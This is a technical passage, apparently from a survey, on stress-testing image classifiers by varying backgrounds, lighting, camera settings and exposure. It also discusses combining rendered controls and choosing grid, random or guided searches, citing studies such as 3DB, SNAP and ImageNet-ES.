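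Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, varied the mismatch gradually. They removed the original objects from 1,137 ImageNet scenes and inserted others, ranked by how different the new object's class was from the old one's. They measured this difference using the final layers of ten trained classifiers, which represent similar classes with similar lists of numbers. Accuracy tended to fall as the mismatch grew in all 35 models tested, by 9 to 19 points in total. The trend remained after the researchers controlled for the object's size, its position and visible boundaries. It did not hold in the same form when they ranked classes by the meaning of their names, so the result applies to classes that classifiers represent as similar, which may differ from those people consider related.

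With some backgrounds, accuracy instead rose as the object became less related to the scene. This happened more often in human surroundings than in nature. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations about what belongs in them.

### 3DB's environments

Leclerc and colleagues rendered objects from 16 ImageNet classes in 20 environment maps, with random poses and sizes. In this test, ResNet-18's accuracy differed fivefold between the "gray pier" and "factory yard" backgrounds. Some objects were much more sensitive to the background than others. For example, the background affected accuracy more for the orange and the lemon than for the tennis ball. The effect could also vary with zoom.

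The researchers then placed one coffee mug in 408 environments. The backgrounds on which ResNet-18 was most accurate looked uncluttered and tended to have tags such as "skies", "field" and "mountain", and those on which it was least accurate tended to have tags such as "indoor", "city" and "building". If a familiar setting helps, accuracy should have been highest indoors, where people usually photograph mugs.

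To test whether clutter was responsible, Leclerc and colleagues passed each background through an edge-detection filter. Such a filter makes a pixel bright where the picture changes sharply and dark where it is smooth. Their measure of complexity is the average brightness of the result:

complexity = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) / N

where e is the filter's output at each of the N pixels. For example, take a picture 100 pixels wide that is black on the left and white on the right. If the filter marks the boundary with one column at 255 and leaves the rest at 0, the complexity is 2.55. Twenty such boundaries would give 51. ResNet-18 mislabelled the mug more often on backgrounds with higher complexity.

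This supports clutter as an explanation, but it doesn't rule out context, because a room with many edges usually also has many objects that suggest other labels. Context may explain some of the strangest errors. The second most common answer was "birdhouse" in the pond environment and "traffic light" on the sidewalk, although neither scene contained the object named. A tester could separate the two explanations by comparing patterned wallpaper, which has many edges and no other objects, with a plain wall that has a single lamp on it. More errors with the wallpaper would favour clutter.

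### The background also lights the object

In a render with an environment map, a pixel where the camera sees past the mug shows the map's brightness L in that direction. Where the camera sees the mug, the brightness of a matte surface is

(ρ/π) ∫ L(ω) · max(0, n · ω) dω

Here ρ is the share of light that the surface reflects, n is the direction it faces, and the integral adds up the light from every direction ω. The factor n · ω is 1 for light that arrives head-on and falls to 0 for light that grazes the surface, and light from behind the surface contributes nothing.

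Most of the light on the visible side of the mug comes from parts of the panorama outside the picture. A camera with a square view 50 degrees across shows only about 6% of the panorama. A patch of the mug that faces the camera gets its light from the half of the panorama behind the camera, and none from the background directly behind the mug.

The apparent effect of clutter in the mug test may therefore be partly due to lighting. In an open field, light reaches the mug from across the sky, while a room may have a few small lamps that leave half the mug dark. Fields and rooms would then differ in both lighting and the number of edges, and either could explain the difference in accuracy. The 3DB experiments didn't hold the lighting fixed, so they can't separate these causes.

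### Keeping the light fixed

The solution is to use two maps, one for the background and one for the lighting. When a ray from the camera misses the mug, the renderer reads the background map. For all other rays, including those that bounce off the mug, it reads the lighting map. The tester then changes only the background map, and every pixel of a solid mug stays the same.

A simpler version gives the same result for solid objects. The tester renders the mug once with a transparent background, saves the picture with its exact mask, and pastes it over each background. Testing 20 backgrounds this way takes only one slow render per pose.

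To find the cause of the fivefold difference, a tester could light the objects with the factory yard's map but show the pier behind them. If accuracy still fell to a fifth, the pier's appearance would be responsible. If accuracy hardly changed, the lighting would be the more likely cause, and the tester could check by lighting the objects with the pier's map and showing the factory yard behind them.

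The fixed light may not suit the new background. For example, a sunlit mug looks odd in a dark cellar. Repeating the test under several lighting maps shows whether the result depends on a particular mismatch. Matte objects are the best choice because shiny and transparent ones are harder to test. A steel kettle would still reflect the old surroundings, and a drinking glass should show the new background through it.

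### Generated backgrounds

Some tests on photographs also keep the light on the object fixed. *ImageNet-E* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used a diffusion model, a noise-removing generator like Stable Diffusion, to redraw the backgrounds of 4,352 animal photographs. At every step, the software put the original object back with a matching amount of noise, so the model could redraw only the surroundings. To make the backgrounds more or less complex, the software steered the model using the strength of the picture's frequency components, which rises with the amount of detail.

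More complex backgrounds lowered accuracy by an average of 9.23 points. The researchers also ran the process without steering, to measure the harm from adding and removing noise. For ResNet-50, this control lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, compared with 7.3 for simpler backgrounds and 13.4 for more complex ones. All the standard models tested lost more accuracy on the complex backgrounds than on the simpler ones. Because the object kept its original lighting, this result is better evidence than 3DB's that clutter matters. The loss on simpler backgrounds suggests that removing useful context also lowers accuracy somewhat.

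Li and colleagues also checked that the edited pictures still resembled ImageNet photographs. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two sets of pictures differ, was 15.57 for their pictures with random backgrounds and 34.99 for ImageNet-9. The lower distance shows that their pictures look more natural than ImageNet-9's pasted ones, but it is not a direct check on the object.

ObjectCompose gives the tester more choice of background. Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024), in *ObjectCompose*, used one model to outline the object, another to write a caption for the photograph, and a third to repaint everything outside the outline. For seven classifiers, average accuracy on 1,000 pictures was:

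| Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 97.7% |
| Repainted from the class name | 94.7% |
| Repainted from a caption | 91.1% |
| Strong colours, worst prompt | 83.4% |
| Strong textures, worst prompt | 81.6% |
| Optimised to fool ResNet-50 | 21.7% |

The researchers chose photographs that the tested classifiers usually got right, so the starting score is unusually high and accuracy was likely to fall somewhat after any change. Naming the class in the background prompt can also add clues to the correct answer. With backgrounds generated this way, the average accuracy of seven CLIP models rose by 4.2 points, perhaps because CLIP's text encoder also guided the image generator.

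Malik and colleagues devised a more direct check for damage to the object and applied it to an earlier editing method, LANCE. They blacked out the backgrounds of the original and edited pictures, leaving only the objects. Average accuracy was 84.4% on the original objects and 71.6% on LANCE's versions. This 12.8-point drop is about as large as the 12.3-point drop LANCE's edits caused with the backgrounds visible, so damage to the objects could explain the whole apparent background effect.

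How a model chooses a label can also make it sensitive to backgrounds. A diffusion classifier tries each class name as a prompt for an image generator and picks the name that best helps the generator predict noise added to the picture. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) reports that one such classifier scored 91.4% on the original pictures, 76.8% with coloured backgrounds and 72.4% with textured ones. On pictures with no background, it scored 81.3%, while OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, scored 97.1%. The diffusion classifier adds up its errors in predicting the noise across the whole picture, so a large background can outweigh a small object.

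Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 classes in 20 settings, such as a beach, a kitchen and a railway track. The average loss for one version of CLIP was even larger, with accuracy 23.8 points lower than on the original photographs. Some classes lost almost nothing, while others lost more than 50 points. Because the comparison is with unedited photographs, some of the loss may come from damage the editing model did to the objects. Blacking out the backgrounds, as in the LANCE test, would show how much of the loss remains when only the object is visible.

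## Changing zoom, lens and exposure

A photographer can make the same mug on the same table look very different by changing only the zoom, lens or exposure. Exposure is the best studied of these. Classifiers are most accurate on photographs close to what a camera's automatic mode would take, and less accurate on much darker or brighter ones. There is less evidence about focal length, although it changes both the apparent shape of an object and the amount of background in view.

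### Position, lens and sensor

| Group | Setting | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| Position | direction of the camera | which sides of the object show |
| Position | distance | size of the object, perspective |
| Lens | focal length | width of the view |
| Lens | aperture | range of distances in focus, amount of light |
| Sensor | shutter time | amount of light, motion blur |
| Sensor | ISO | amplification of the signal, visibility of noise |

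Photographers give the aperture as an f-number, which is the focal length divided by the diameter of the lens opening, so f/16 is a smaller opening than f/4.

3DB's camera control has six continuous parameters for position and lens. By default, the focal length ranges from 10 to 400 (millimetres in Blender), the aperture from 1 to 32, and the zoom factor from 0.5 to 2. The other three parameters are the camera's coordinates relative to the object, with x and y from −1 to 1 and z from 0 to 1. The control sets the aperture and focal length, points the camera at the object from the given coordinates, then moves the camera to match the requested zoom.

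This last move overrides the distance in the coordinates, so they set only the direction. The viewpoints (1, 0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0, 0.25) give the same final picture. A search policy that draws the coordinates uniformly samples some directions more often than others, because the box of permitted values extends further towards its corners. A corner is √3 times as far from the object as the middle of a face, and the number of draws per unit of solid angle grows with the cube of that distance, so directions near a corner get about 5.2 times as many renders as those near the middle of a face. A tester who wants even coverage can discard any draw more than one unit from the object.

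### Focal length at constant zoom

Because the control keeps the object at the requested size, a longer lens moves the camera back. For an object of width W at distance d, a lens of focal length F forms an image of width

w = F · W / d

For a mug 9 cm wide and 8 cm deep that fills half the width of a 36 mm sensor, the formula gives d = 5F. The last column shows how much of a wall 2 metres behind the mug fits in the picture.

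| Focal length | Distance to mug | Size of near side relative to far side | Width of wall in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 mm | 12 cm | 2.0 | 3.2 m |
| 50 mm | 25 cm | 1.4 | 1.6 m |
| 100 mm | 50 cm | 1.2 | 0.9 m |
| 400 mm | 2 m | 1.04 | 0.36 m |

Film-makers use this effect in the dolly zoom, which Blender's *Camera* manual page describes as moving the camera towards an object while reducing the focal length. At 10 mm, the lower end of 3DB's default range, the camera would be 1 cm from the near side of the mug, making that side look nine times as large as the far side. Few training photographs look like that, so a tester should probably narrow the range.

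With an environment map, the background is effectively infinitely far away. Moving the camera doesn't change how much of it is in view, but changing the focal length does. A 50 mm lens covers about 40 degrees of the panorama and a 400 mm lens about 5. The maps that Leclerc and colleagues used were about 2,000 pixels around, so at 400 mm the background would come from a strip less than 30 pixels wide. A classification error at that focal length might be due to the low-resolution background instead of the flattened perspective.

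Focal length also affects background blur. Blender's code makes the diameter of the lens opening equal to the focal length divided by the f-number, so at f/4 it is 12.5 mm for a 50 mm lens and 100 mm for a 400 mm lens. If the camera focuses on the mug and the mug stays the same size in the image, a very distant background has eight times as wide a blur with the longer lens. Raising the f-number in proportion to the focal length keeps this blur constant. With a plain white background, the main difference between the lenses is perspective.

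### Accuracy against zoom

Leclerc and colleagues report that ResNet-18's accuracy depended strongly on zoom, more so for some objects than for others. They don't give separate results for focal length or aperture.

In their most specific example, ResNet-18 was usually very accurate on an orange at a zoom factor of 2, but failed at that zoom in a well-lit mountain environment called "kiara late-afternoon". If a factor of 2 doubles the object's width compared with a view that just fits it, the orange would cover the entire frame. The environment could then affect the picture only by lighting the orange, so the failure may be due more to lighting than to background.

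Low and high zoom can also reduce accuracy for different reasons. At a zoom of 0.5, the object has about a quarter as many pixels as at 1 and loses fine detail. At 2, much of a drill or a hammer lies outside the picture. A tester who finds low accuracy at 0.5 can crop and enlarge a high-resolution render of the same scene. If accuracy recovers, the problem was the object's small size in the classifier's input, not its angle to the camera.

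### Exposure value

3DB's camera control has no shutter time or ISO, and the main evidence about these settings comes from real cameras. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025), in *SNAP*, combine them with the f-number N into one exposure value:

EV = log₂(N² / t) − log₂(ISO / 100)

Here t is the shutter time in seconds. Raising the EV by 1, a step that photographers call a stop, halves the exposure. Different settings can have the same EV and produce equally bright pictures, which is called exposure equivalence. In the following examples, the mug slides across the table at half a metre per second:

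| f-number | Shutter time | ISO | EV | Movement while the shutter is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f/5.6 | 1/250 s | 400 | 10.9 | 2 mm |
| f/16 | 1/30 s | 400 | 10.9 | 17 mm |
| f/5.6 | 1/2000 s | 3200 | 10.9 | 0.25 mm |

The two settings at ISO 400 admit the same amount of light, because the f/16 opening has about an eighth of the area of the other and the shutter stays open about eight times as long. At f/16 the moving mug smears, but objects in front of and behind it look sharper because the out-of-focus discs are only about a third as wide.

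The setting at ISO 3200 lets in an eighth of the light. *Towards Controllable Real Image Denoising with Camera Parameters* (2025) explains that a higher ISO amplifies the sensor's output, which allows a shorter shutter time at the same exposure. Amplification doesn't restore the missing light, so if most of the noise comes from the random arrival of light, the noise is √8 (about 2.8) times as strong relative to the picture.

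### SNAP's photographs

To test these settings, Kotseruba and Tsotsos built a small studio in a blacked-out room, with a grey cloth on the table and an LED panel on each side. They photographed 100 scenes, ten for each of ten kinds of object: backpack, tie, water bottle, cup, laptop, computer mouse, remote control, keyboard, phone and comic book. Each scene had two to five objects of one kind in ordinary poses.

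A computer ran the camera, a Canon EOS Rebel T7, through 18 shutter times from 1/4000 of a second to 30 seconds, seven ISO values from 100 to 6400, and five f-numbers from 5.6 to 22. The researchers used all 630 combinations at two light levels, 1,000 lux (roughly an overcast day) and 10 lux (twilight), and kept the focal length at 35 mm. They discarded photographs that were more than 95% pure black or pure white, and the final set has 37,558 images.

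They sorted the photographs by EV offset, the number of stops from the camera's automatic exposure. An offset of −1 means half the light of the automatic setting, and +1 means twice as much. The offset puts photographs from the bright and dim conditions on one scale, even though the automatic setting was about EV 11 in the bright condition and EV 5 in the dim one.

### Accuracy against exposure

The study covered 52 models: 23 image classifiers, 16 object detectors and 13 multimodal language models. The classifiers were most accurate at offsets between −2 and 2. Only two of them, both versions of CLIP, had an average accuracy on SNAP comparable to their ImageNet score. The accuracy of the others dropped by 10 to 50%.

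This average includes many photographs too dark or too bright for anyone to keep, so it overstates how badly the classifiers handle ordinary pictures of these objects. At offsets from −2 to 2, eight of the ten best classifiers matched or exceeded their ImageNet scores. Some of the remaining loss came from phones. Many classifiers trained on ImageNet recognised fewer than 30% of the phones and often labelled them iPods, because ImageNet's phones are mostly flip phones and keyboard phones. Missing every phone would lower accuracy by 10 percentage points on a set of ten equally common classes, whatever the exposure.

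Classifiers lost more accuracy on under-exposed photographs than on over-exposed ones. This may be partly because keyboards and remotes are often black and keep a clear outline when over-exposure turns the cloth they lie on white. But the object detectors, which also have to locate each object, did worse on over-exposed photographs, so the difference can't come from the photographs alone. The detectors still placed their boxes fairly well at extreme exposures, and most of their errors came from failing to recognise objects.

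Large models trained on many images performed best. Every classifier that scored above 80% had at least 200 million parameters and at least 400 million training images. A large ConvNeXt with CLIP training scored over 70% even at exposure offsets of −5, where pictures look almost black, and +8, where they look almost white.

### People and multimodal models

Kotseruba and Tsotsos also showed 8,600 of the photographs to 43 people, 200 to each. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds before a masking image replaced it, and the person then named the kind of object or counted the objects. The 13 multimodal language models answered the same questions.

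Over all exposures, people were right 66% of the time, and the best model, Qwen2-VL-7B, was right 77% of the time. People did better than the models on well-exposed photographs, reaching 89% at an offset of 1, while the three best models reached between 77% and 80%. Most of the human advantage there must have come from counting, since four models beat people's best score of 98.3% at choosing the kind of object from a list. All 13 models had 8 billion parameters or fewer and are well behind current models.

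People's overall score was low because their answers fell to chance at offsets below −3. Comparing this score with the models' is only partly fair, because a model receives the stored pixel values directly and can use differences too faint for a person to see on a screen, especially in a fifth of a second. On over-exposed photographs, people stayed accurate and beat nearly all the models. Those photographs evidently contained enough information to answer the questions, so the models' errors on them are better evidence of a weakness in the models.

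### Near-identical photographs

Photographs of one scene with the same EV offset look nearly the same, so a reliable classifier should give them the same label. SNAP's measure of this is parameter sensitivity. For each such set, the researchers divide the standard deviation of the scores by their mean:

CV = σ / μ

Parameter sensitivity is the percentage of sets with a coefficient of variation above 1. For some classifiers it exceeded 20%, and for the top five it was nearly 10%. Sensitivity was also high within the well-exposed range.

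For top-1 accuracy, this measure leaves out much of the inconsistency. Each answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If a share p of the answers is right, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which gives

CV = √((1 − p) / p)

The coefficient of variation (CV) exceeds 1 only when p, the share of right answers, is below one half. With 20 photographs in a set, a classifier that gets 8 right has a CV of 1.22 and counts as sensitive. One that gets 12 right has a CV of 0.82 and doesn't count, although its answers are just as mixed. The true share of sets with mixed answers is therefore higher than the published figures, and the measure tends to favour accurate classifiers. Reporting the percentage of sets that contain both right and wrong answers would avoid this.

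The photographs in a set also differ in noise and depth of field, as in the worked examples above. Comparing only pairs with the same aperture and light level would help show whether noise changes the label.

### Photographing pictures again

SNAP has only ten kinds of object because arranging and photographing each scene takes hours. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) covered 200 classes by photographing existing pictures. The researchers displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographed each one with the room lights on and off. Their dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs.

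For the 1,000 test pictures, the camera took five shots with auto exposure and one at each of 27 manual settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| ISO | 250, 2000, 16000 |
| Shutter time | 1/4, 1/60, 1/1000 s |
| Aperture | f/5, f/9, f/16 |

A screen gives off its own light, so lamps have less effect on it than on ordinary objects. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, therefore printed the 1,000 test pictures on A4 plastic banners. They photographed the banners under six combinations of lamp brightness and direction, using the same 27 camera settings and five automatic shots for each. This set, ImageNet-ES Diverse, has 192,000 photographs. A print is still flat, so neither set shows how light and focus vary across a solid object.

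### Choosing the exposure by confidence

The 2025 work also introduced Lens, a method that uses the classifier's confidence to choose the exposure. The camera photographs the scene at several settings, the classifier labels every photograph, and Lens keeps the one labeled with the highest confidence. The method needs no correct labels and no retraining. Average accuracy across twelve model configurations rose from 59.8% with auto exposure to 85.6% with Lens on ImageNet-ES, and from 34.2% to 59.8% on ImageNet-ES Diverse. The largest reported gain, 47.58 percentage points, is over a randomly chosen setting.

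The two papers' results suggest that most of Lens's gain comes from avoiding bad exposures, even though it is meant to adapt to each scene. The table compares these results for ImageNet-ES. The "best fixed setting" is the manual setting that turned out to give the highest accuracy on the test pictures.

| Model | Original pictures | Auto exposure | Average of 27 settings | Best fixed setting | Lens |
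|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% | 78.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% | 81.2% |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% | 93.0% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

The best fixed setting beat Lens for all eleven models that appear in both papers. The comparison is unfair to Lens, which came close without the correct labels needed to find that setting. But a user with a fixed camera and steady lighting could get a similar benefit by testing a few settings once on labelled pictures. On ImageNet-ES Diverse, which has six kinds of lighting, a fixed setting chosen as a compromise across both datasets averaged 58.3%, only 1.5 points below Lens.

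ResNet-50 did worse with auto exposure than with an average manual setting. This may not hold for ordinary scenes, because the camera was photographing a glowing screen in a dark room, which is an unusual subject for its light meter. In new photographs made for *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues, 2026), Lens did no better on average than auto exposure.

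Another limitation is that the scene has to stay still for the 2.41 seconds needed to take all 27 photographs. A version that prioritizes short shutter times takes 0.16 seconds. With two small networks, it was about as accurate as the full version on ImageNet-ES but 8 to 10 points less accurate on the printed pictures, where short shutter times often leave the photograph too dark.

Confidence can also mislead, because a classifier may be very sure of a wrong label. *Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead selects several photographs whose internal CLIP features are closest to those of ordinary ImageNet pictures, and combines the predictions for them by vote. This method scored 87.9% on ImageNet-ES and 67.3% on ImageNet-ES Diverse, two to three percentage points above the best combination of Lens with another adaptation method.

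### Capture bias

Capture bias is the uneven coverage of camera settings in a collection of photographs. Kotseruba and Tsotsos looked for it in 13 training datasets with 1.3 billion images in total. Only 44.7 million images still had a record of their shutter time, aperture and ISO. In this small and possibly unrepresentative share, 72% of the photographs were taken in automatic modes. Most showed well-lit scenes, and the settings clustered at a few common values, such as ISO 100, 200 and 400.

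Newer collections can have the same bias. In *Places in the Wild* (2026), a set of high-resolution photographs for vision research, 99.3% of the pictures were taken in one automatic mode and 95% at a focal length of 24 mm.

If classifiers learn mainly from such pictures, they should be most accurate near the automatic exposure. SNAP's results fit this prediction, but dark and bright pictures also contain less information, which would lower accuracy even after balanced training. The over-exposed photographs that people could still read are stronger evidence for capture bias.

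Baek, Park and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet pictures and then replacing half of them with photographs from a separate part of ImageNet-ES. Accuracy on the ImageNet-ES test photographs rose from 49.6% to 55.8%, with no loss on the original pictures. Some of this gain may come from the model adapting to photographs of a screen, since the training and test photographs used the same camera and screen. Training on strong digital distortions, including AugMix, raised accuracy on ImageNet-C's simulated blur and noise from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%.

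Capture bias could also cause errors at normal exposures if a classifier learns to associate a type of camera with certain objects. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found that the features of vision models can contain information about the camera. They covered the central 95% of each photograph and trained a simple classifier to identify the camera's maker from the features of 47 vision models. With nine makers, guessing would score 11.1%. The classifier scored more than 20% with every model that had learned from pictures paired with text, such as CLIP, and more than 30% with some of them.

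Finding these traces doesn't prove that a model uses them to label objects. SNAP can't show whether it does, because all its photographs come from one camera. Ramos and colleagues also collected 730 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same scene taken with a recent smartphone and an older digital camera. Counting how often a classifier's label changes within a pair would measure the camera's overall effect, including any difference in sharpness or colour. To isolate the effect of learned associations between cameras and classes, a researcher could train two classifiers on the same objects, one on photographs where each class comes from one type of camera and one on photographs where the cameras are mixed evenly within each class.

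## Combining controls and choosing which scenes to render

Combining controls can reveal failures that no single control would. Leclerc and colleagues had to vary zoom and background together to find that ResNet-18 failed on an enlarged orange in one mountain environment. But controls may interfere with one another, and there are soon too many possible scenes to render them all.

### From several controls to one picture

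To combine controls, the software applies the rendered controls to the scene one after another, renders the result, and then applies the post-processing controls to the image. With two controls of each kind, the classifier receives

x = h₂(h₁(R(g₂(g₁(φ)))))

The innermost function acts first. For example, g₁ could turn the mug, g₂ place the camera, h₁ blur the picture and h₂ add noise.

After the render, the software should undo the controls in the reverse of the order it applied them. Suppose two controls, g₁ and g₂, each save the mug's position before moving it. First g₁ moves the mug from 0 to 0.5, and then g₂ moves it to 0.8. Undoing g₂ and then g₁ returns the mug to 0.5 and then to 0. If the software undoes g₁ first, the mug goes to 0 and then to 0.5, the position g₂ saved, so the next render starts from the wrong place.

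### When the order changes the picture

As an earlier example showed, the result of two quarter turns of a mug depends on their order. The effect of order is much smaller for small turns. With turns of 5 degrees about two perpendicular axes, the two orders give orientations only 0.4 degrees apart. The difference is about 15 degrees for 30-degree turns and 120 degrees for 90-degree turns. Order therefore hardly matters in a test of slight tilts, but it does in a test that covers the full circle.

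The order of blur and noise also matters. A blur that averages each block of 5 by 5 pixels reduces independent noise already in the picture to a fifth of its strength and turns fine grain into soft blotches, while noise added after the blur keeps its full strength. The mug is equally blurred either way, so only the noise differs. Blur should normally come first, as it does in a camera.

Some orders also destroy information. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, define a brightness change as adding a number to every pixel and a contrast change as multiplying every pixel by a number. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the software cuts off anything outside that range. With an addition of 0.2 and a multiplication by 0.7, both within the ranges they used, two bright pixels change as follows:

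| Original value | Brightness first | Contrast first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

When the brightness change comes first, both pixels reach the limit of 1 and become identical, so any detail that depended on their difference is lost.

### Testing the effect of order

Hsiung and colleagues studied how much the order of image changes affects a classifier. They combined five changes to finished pictures: hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. A search adjusted the strength of each change in turn to increase the classifier's loss, which rises as the correct label gets less probability. They compared random orders with orders that a second search chose to do the most harm.

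A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.1% of unaltered ImageNet pictures. Its accuracy fell to 31.2% when the changes were applied in random orders and to 20.6% with the chosen orders. Some of this loss may not reflect a weakness in the network, because the hue could shift to any colour, and a picture of an orange turned blue is arguably no longer a fair test.

The researchers also paired each change with adversarial noise, a faint pattern tailored to the network, and tried both orders. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist such noise. Applying the contrast change before the noise caused errors on 58.2% of the pictures that the network had originally classified correctly, compared with 48.8% when the noise came first. The other four changes also caused more errors when they came before the noise, by 3.3 to 8.0 percentage points. This is probably because the noise is tailored to exact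 pixel values, which any later change disturbs.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of order, because the search chose new strengths for each order. It also stopped as soon as the classifier made an error, so some pictures didn't receive all the changes. A cleaner test would keep the strengths fixed and vary only the order. Five changes have 120 possible orders, few enough to try them all on a sample of pictures.

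### Controls that cancel each other

Two controls may also set the same property. 3DB's position control shifts the object vertically by offset_z, while *threedb.controls.blender.pin to ground* describes a control that pins the object to the ground at height z_ground. If the pinning happens last, it probably overwrites the shift. The mug would then stand at the same height in every render, even though the log would list different offsets.

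Changes to an object's size can conflict with the camera control in a similar way. 3DB's tutorial gives changing the object's scale as an example of a rendered control, but 3DB's camera control moves the camera last, to match the requested zoom. This implies that the camera control cancels any earlier enlargement. If the mug becomes twice as wide, the camera moves twice as far away, and the mug's width in the picture stays the same.

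With an environment map, moving the camera doesn't change the background, so the two renders would be almost identical. A tester who compared accuracy at the two logged sizes would wrongly conclude that size doesn't matter. An enlargement made after the camera control should remain visible. The tester can check this by counting the mug's pixels in the segmentation maps. Doubling the mug's width and height should roughly quadruple the count. Varying apparent size only through the zoom factor is simpler.

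3DB's occlusion control also depends on the camera's position. It places a second object between the camera and the main object to cover a chosen share of the main object, from 1% to 80%. If the camera moves afterwards, the second object may cover a different share from the one in the log, or none at all.

### Counting the scenes in a grid

Once the controls work together, the search policy determines which combinations to render. A grid search picks a few values for each parameter and renders every combination. With k values for each of d parameters, this takes k^d renders. Five values for each of three angles give 125 scenes, and adding the camera control's six parameters raises the total to 5⁹ = 1,953,125.

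The table applies the figures that Leclerc and colleagues reported, 15 seconds per image and about 100 images per second across many machines:

| What varies | Renders | One render at a time | 100 images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 angles | 125 | 31 minutes | about 1 second |
| 3 angles and 6 camera parameters | 1,953,125 | about 8,100 hours | 5.4 hours |
| The same for 16 objects in 20 environments | 625,000,000 | almost 300 years | 72 days |

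Parallel rendering makes the nine-parameter grid practical for one object in one environment, but each additional parameter with five values would multiply the time by five.

A grid search may also render the same scene more than once. 3DB's sample file for grid search varies three angles from −3.14 to 3.14 radians, with five values each. If the values are evenly spaced and include both ends of the range, they are −180, −90, 0, 90 and 180 degrees. The first and last are the same angle, and different combinations of quarter turns often give the same orientation. The 125 renders would show only 24 distinct orientations, some much more often than others. Using −144, −72, 0, 72 and 144 degrees instead would make all 125 orientations different.

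### Random search

A random search draws a new value for every parameter in each render. In 3DB's configuration files, a random search with "samples: 5" renders five scenes, while a grid search over three angles with "samples_per_dim: 5" renders 125. A fair comparison of the two policies would use the same number of renders for each, which here means setting "samples" to 125.

Research on hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training a network, explains why random search often handles many parameters better than a grid search. With N trials in d dimensions, a grid tests only N^(1/d) values of each parameter. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the example of 60 trials with six parameters, where a grid tests about two values of each parameter and random search tests 60. Bergstra and Bengio made this argument in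 2012. Random search works best when only a few of the parameters have much effect.

Suppose a classifier fails on a mug only within a 20-degree range of yaw, and the other two angles don't matter. A grid of 125 renders tests five yaw values 72 degrees apart, each of them 25 times. If the range is equally likely to lie anywhere, there is a 28% chance that the grid includes a yaw value inside it. With 125 random yaw values, the chance that at least one falls inside the range is 99.9%.

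The advantage shrinks when more parameters matter. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) analyses a case in which success requires each important parameter to fall in one half of its range. With m important parameters, the chance of at least one success in K draws is

1 − (1 − 1/2^m)^K

Ten draws have a 94% chance of succeeding if two of nine parameters matter, but a 2% chance if all nine do. Adding unimportant parameters to a random search doesn't lower the chance of success, because they don't appear in the formula.

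Random search also makes it easy to estimate average accuracy. For independent draws, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / N)

where p is the true accuracy and N the number of renders. The number of parameters doesn't matter here either. With 10,000 random renders, the standard error is at most half a percentage point, whether the test varies three parameters or nine. That takes under two minutes at 100 images per second, compared with 5.4 hours for the nine-parameter grid.

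Another advantage of random sampling, according to *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021), is that a tester can always add more samples, while making a grid finer is more complicated. The survey also mentions Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the samples more evenly. For 100 renders, it divides each parameter's range into 100 equal slices and samples each slice exactly once.

Grids are still useful for comparing specific values under matched conditions, such as 20 backgrounds with the same set of poses. With a random search, one background might get more of the difficult poses by chance. A tester can also combine the two methods by drawing 500 poses at random and rendering each on all 20 backgrounds.

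### Guided search

Grid and random searches choose scenes without using the classifier's outputs. A guided search uses earlier outputs to choose what to try next, so it can find failures with far fewer images. Hsiung and colleagues compared a guided search with grid searches in tests of five picture changes. A grid with ten strengths per change needs 100,000 pictures for a single order of the changes. Their guided search used the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each strength. With five starting points and ten steps for each change, it needed about 250 evaluations per picture and caused errors more often than the grids did.

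Gradients are harder to get for 3D scenes because standard renderers don't provide them. Alcorn and colleagues compared two ways around this with a constrained random search. One was to use a differentiable renderer. The other was to estimate the gradient with finite differences, by rendering the scene with a parameter w slightly higher and slightly lower:

∂L/∂w ≈ (L(w + h/2) − L(w − h/2)) / h

L is the loss for a chosen wrong label, such as "fireboat" for a fire engine, and h was 0.001. The search then moved every parameter a short distance in the direction that made the wrong label more likely.

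The constrained random search first tried ten random poses at each of 30 distances, because distance strongly affected the classifier's answers. It then drew new poses from the range between the two most promising distances. The gradient methods also started from the best pose from the first round.

For each of their thirty objects, the researchers chose the 50 wrong labels that an earlier random search had produced most often. Each method had 50 attempts per label, with 100 steps in each attempt:

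| Method | Median share of attempts that produced the chosen label | Median confidence in that label |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

Alcorn and colleagues warn that the result for the differentiable renderer isn't directly comparable with the other two. They had to match its lighting by eye and subdivide the meshes by hand, and some differences between the images remained. They also found its gradients noisy. The 32% is therefore weak evidence about differentiable renderers in general, particularly as this one dates from 2018.

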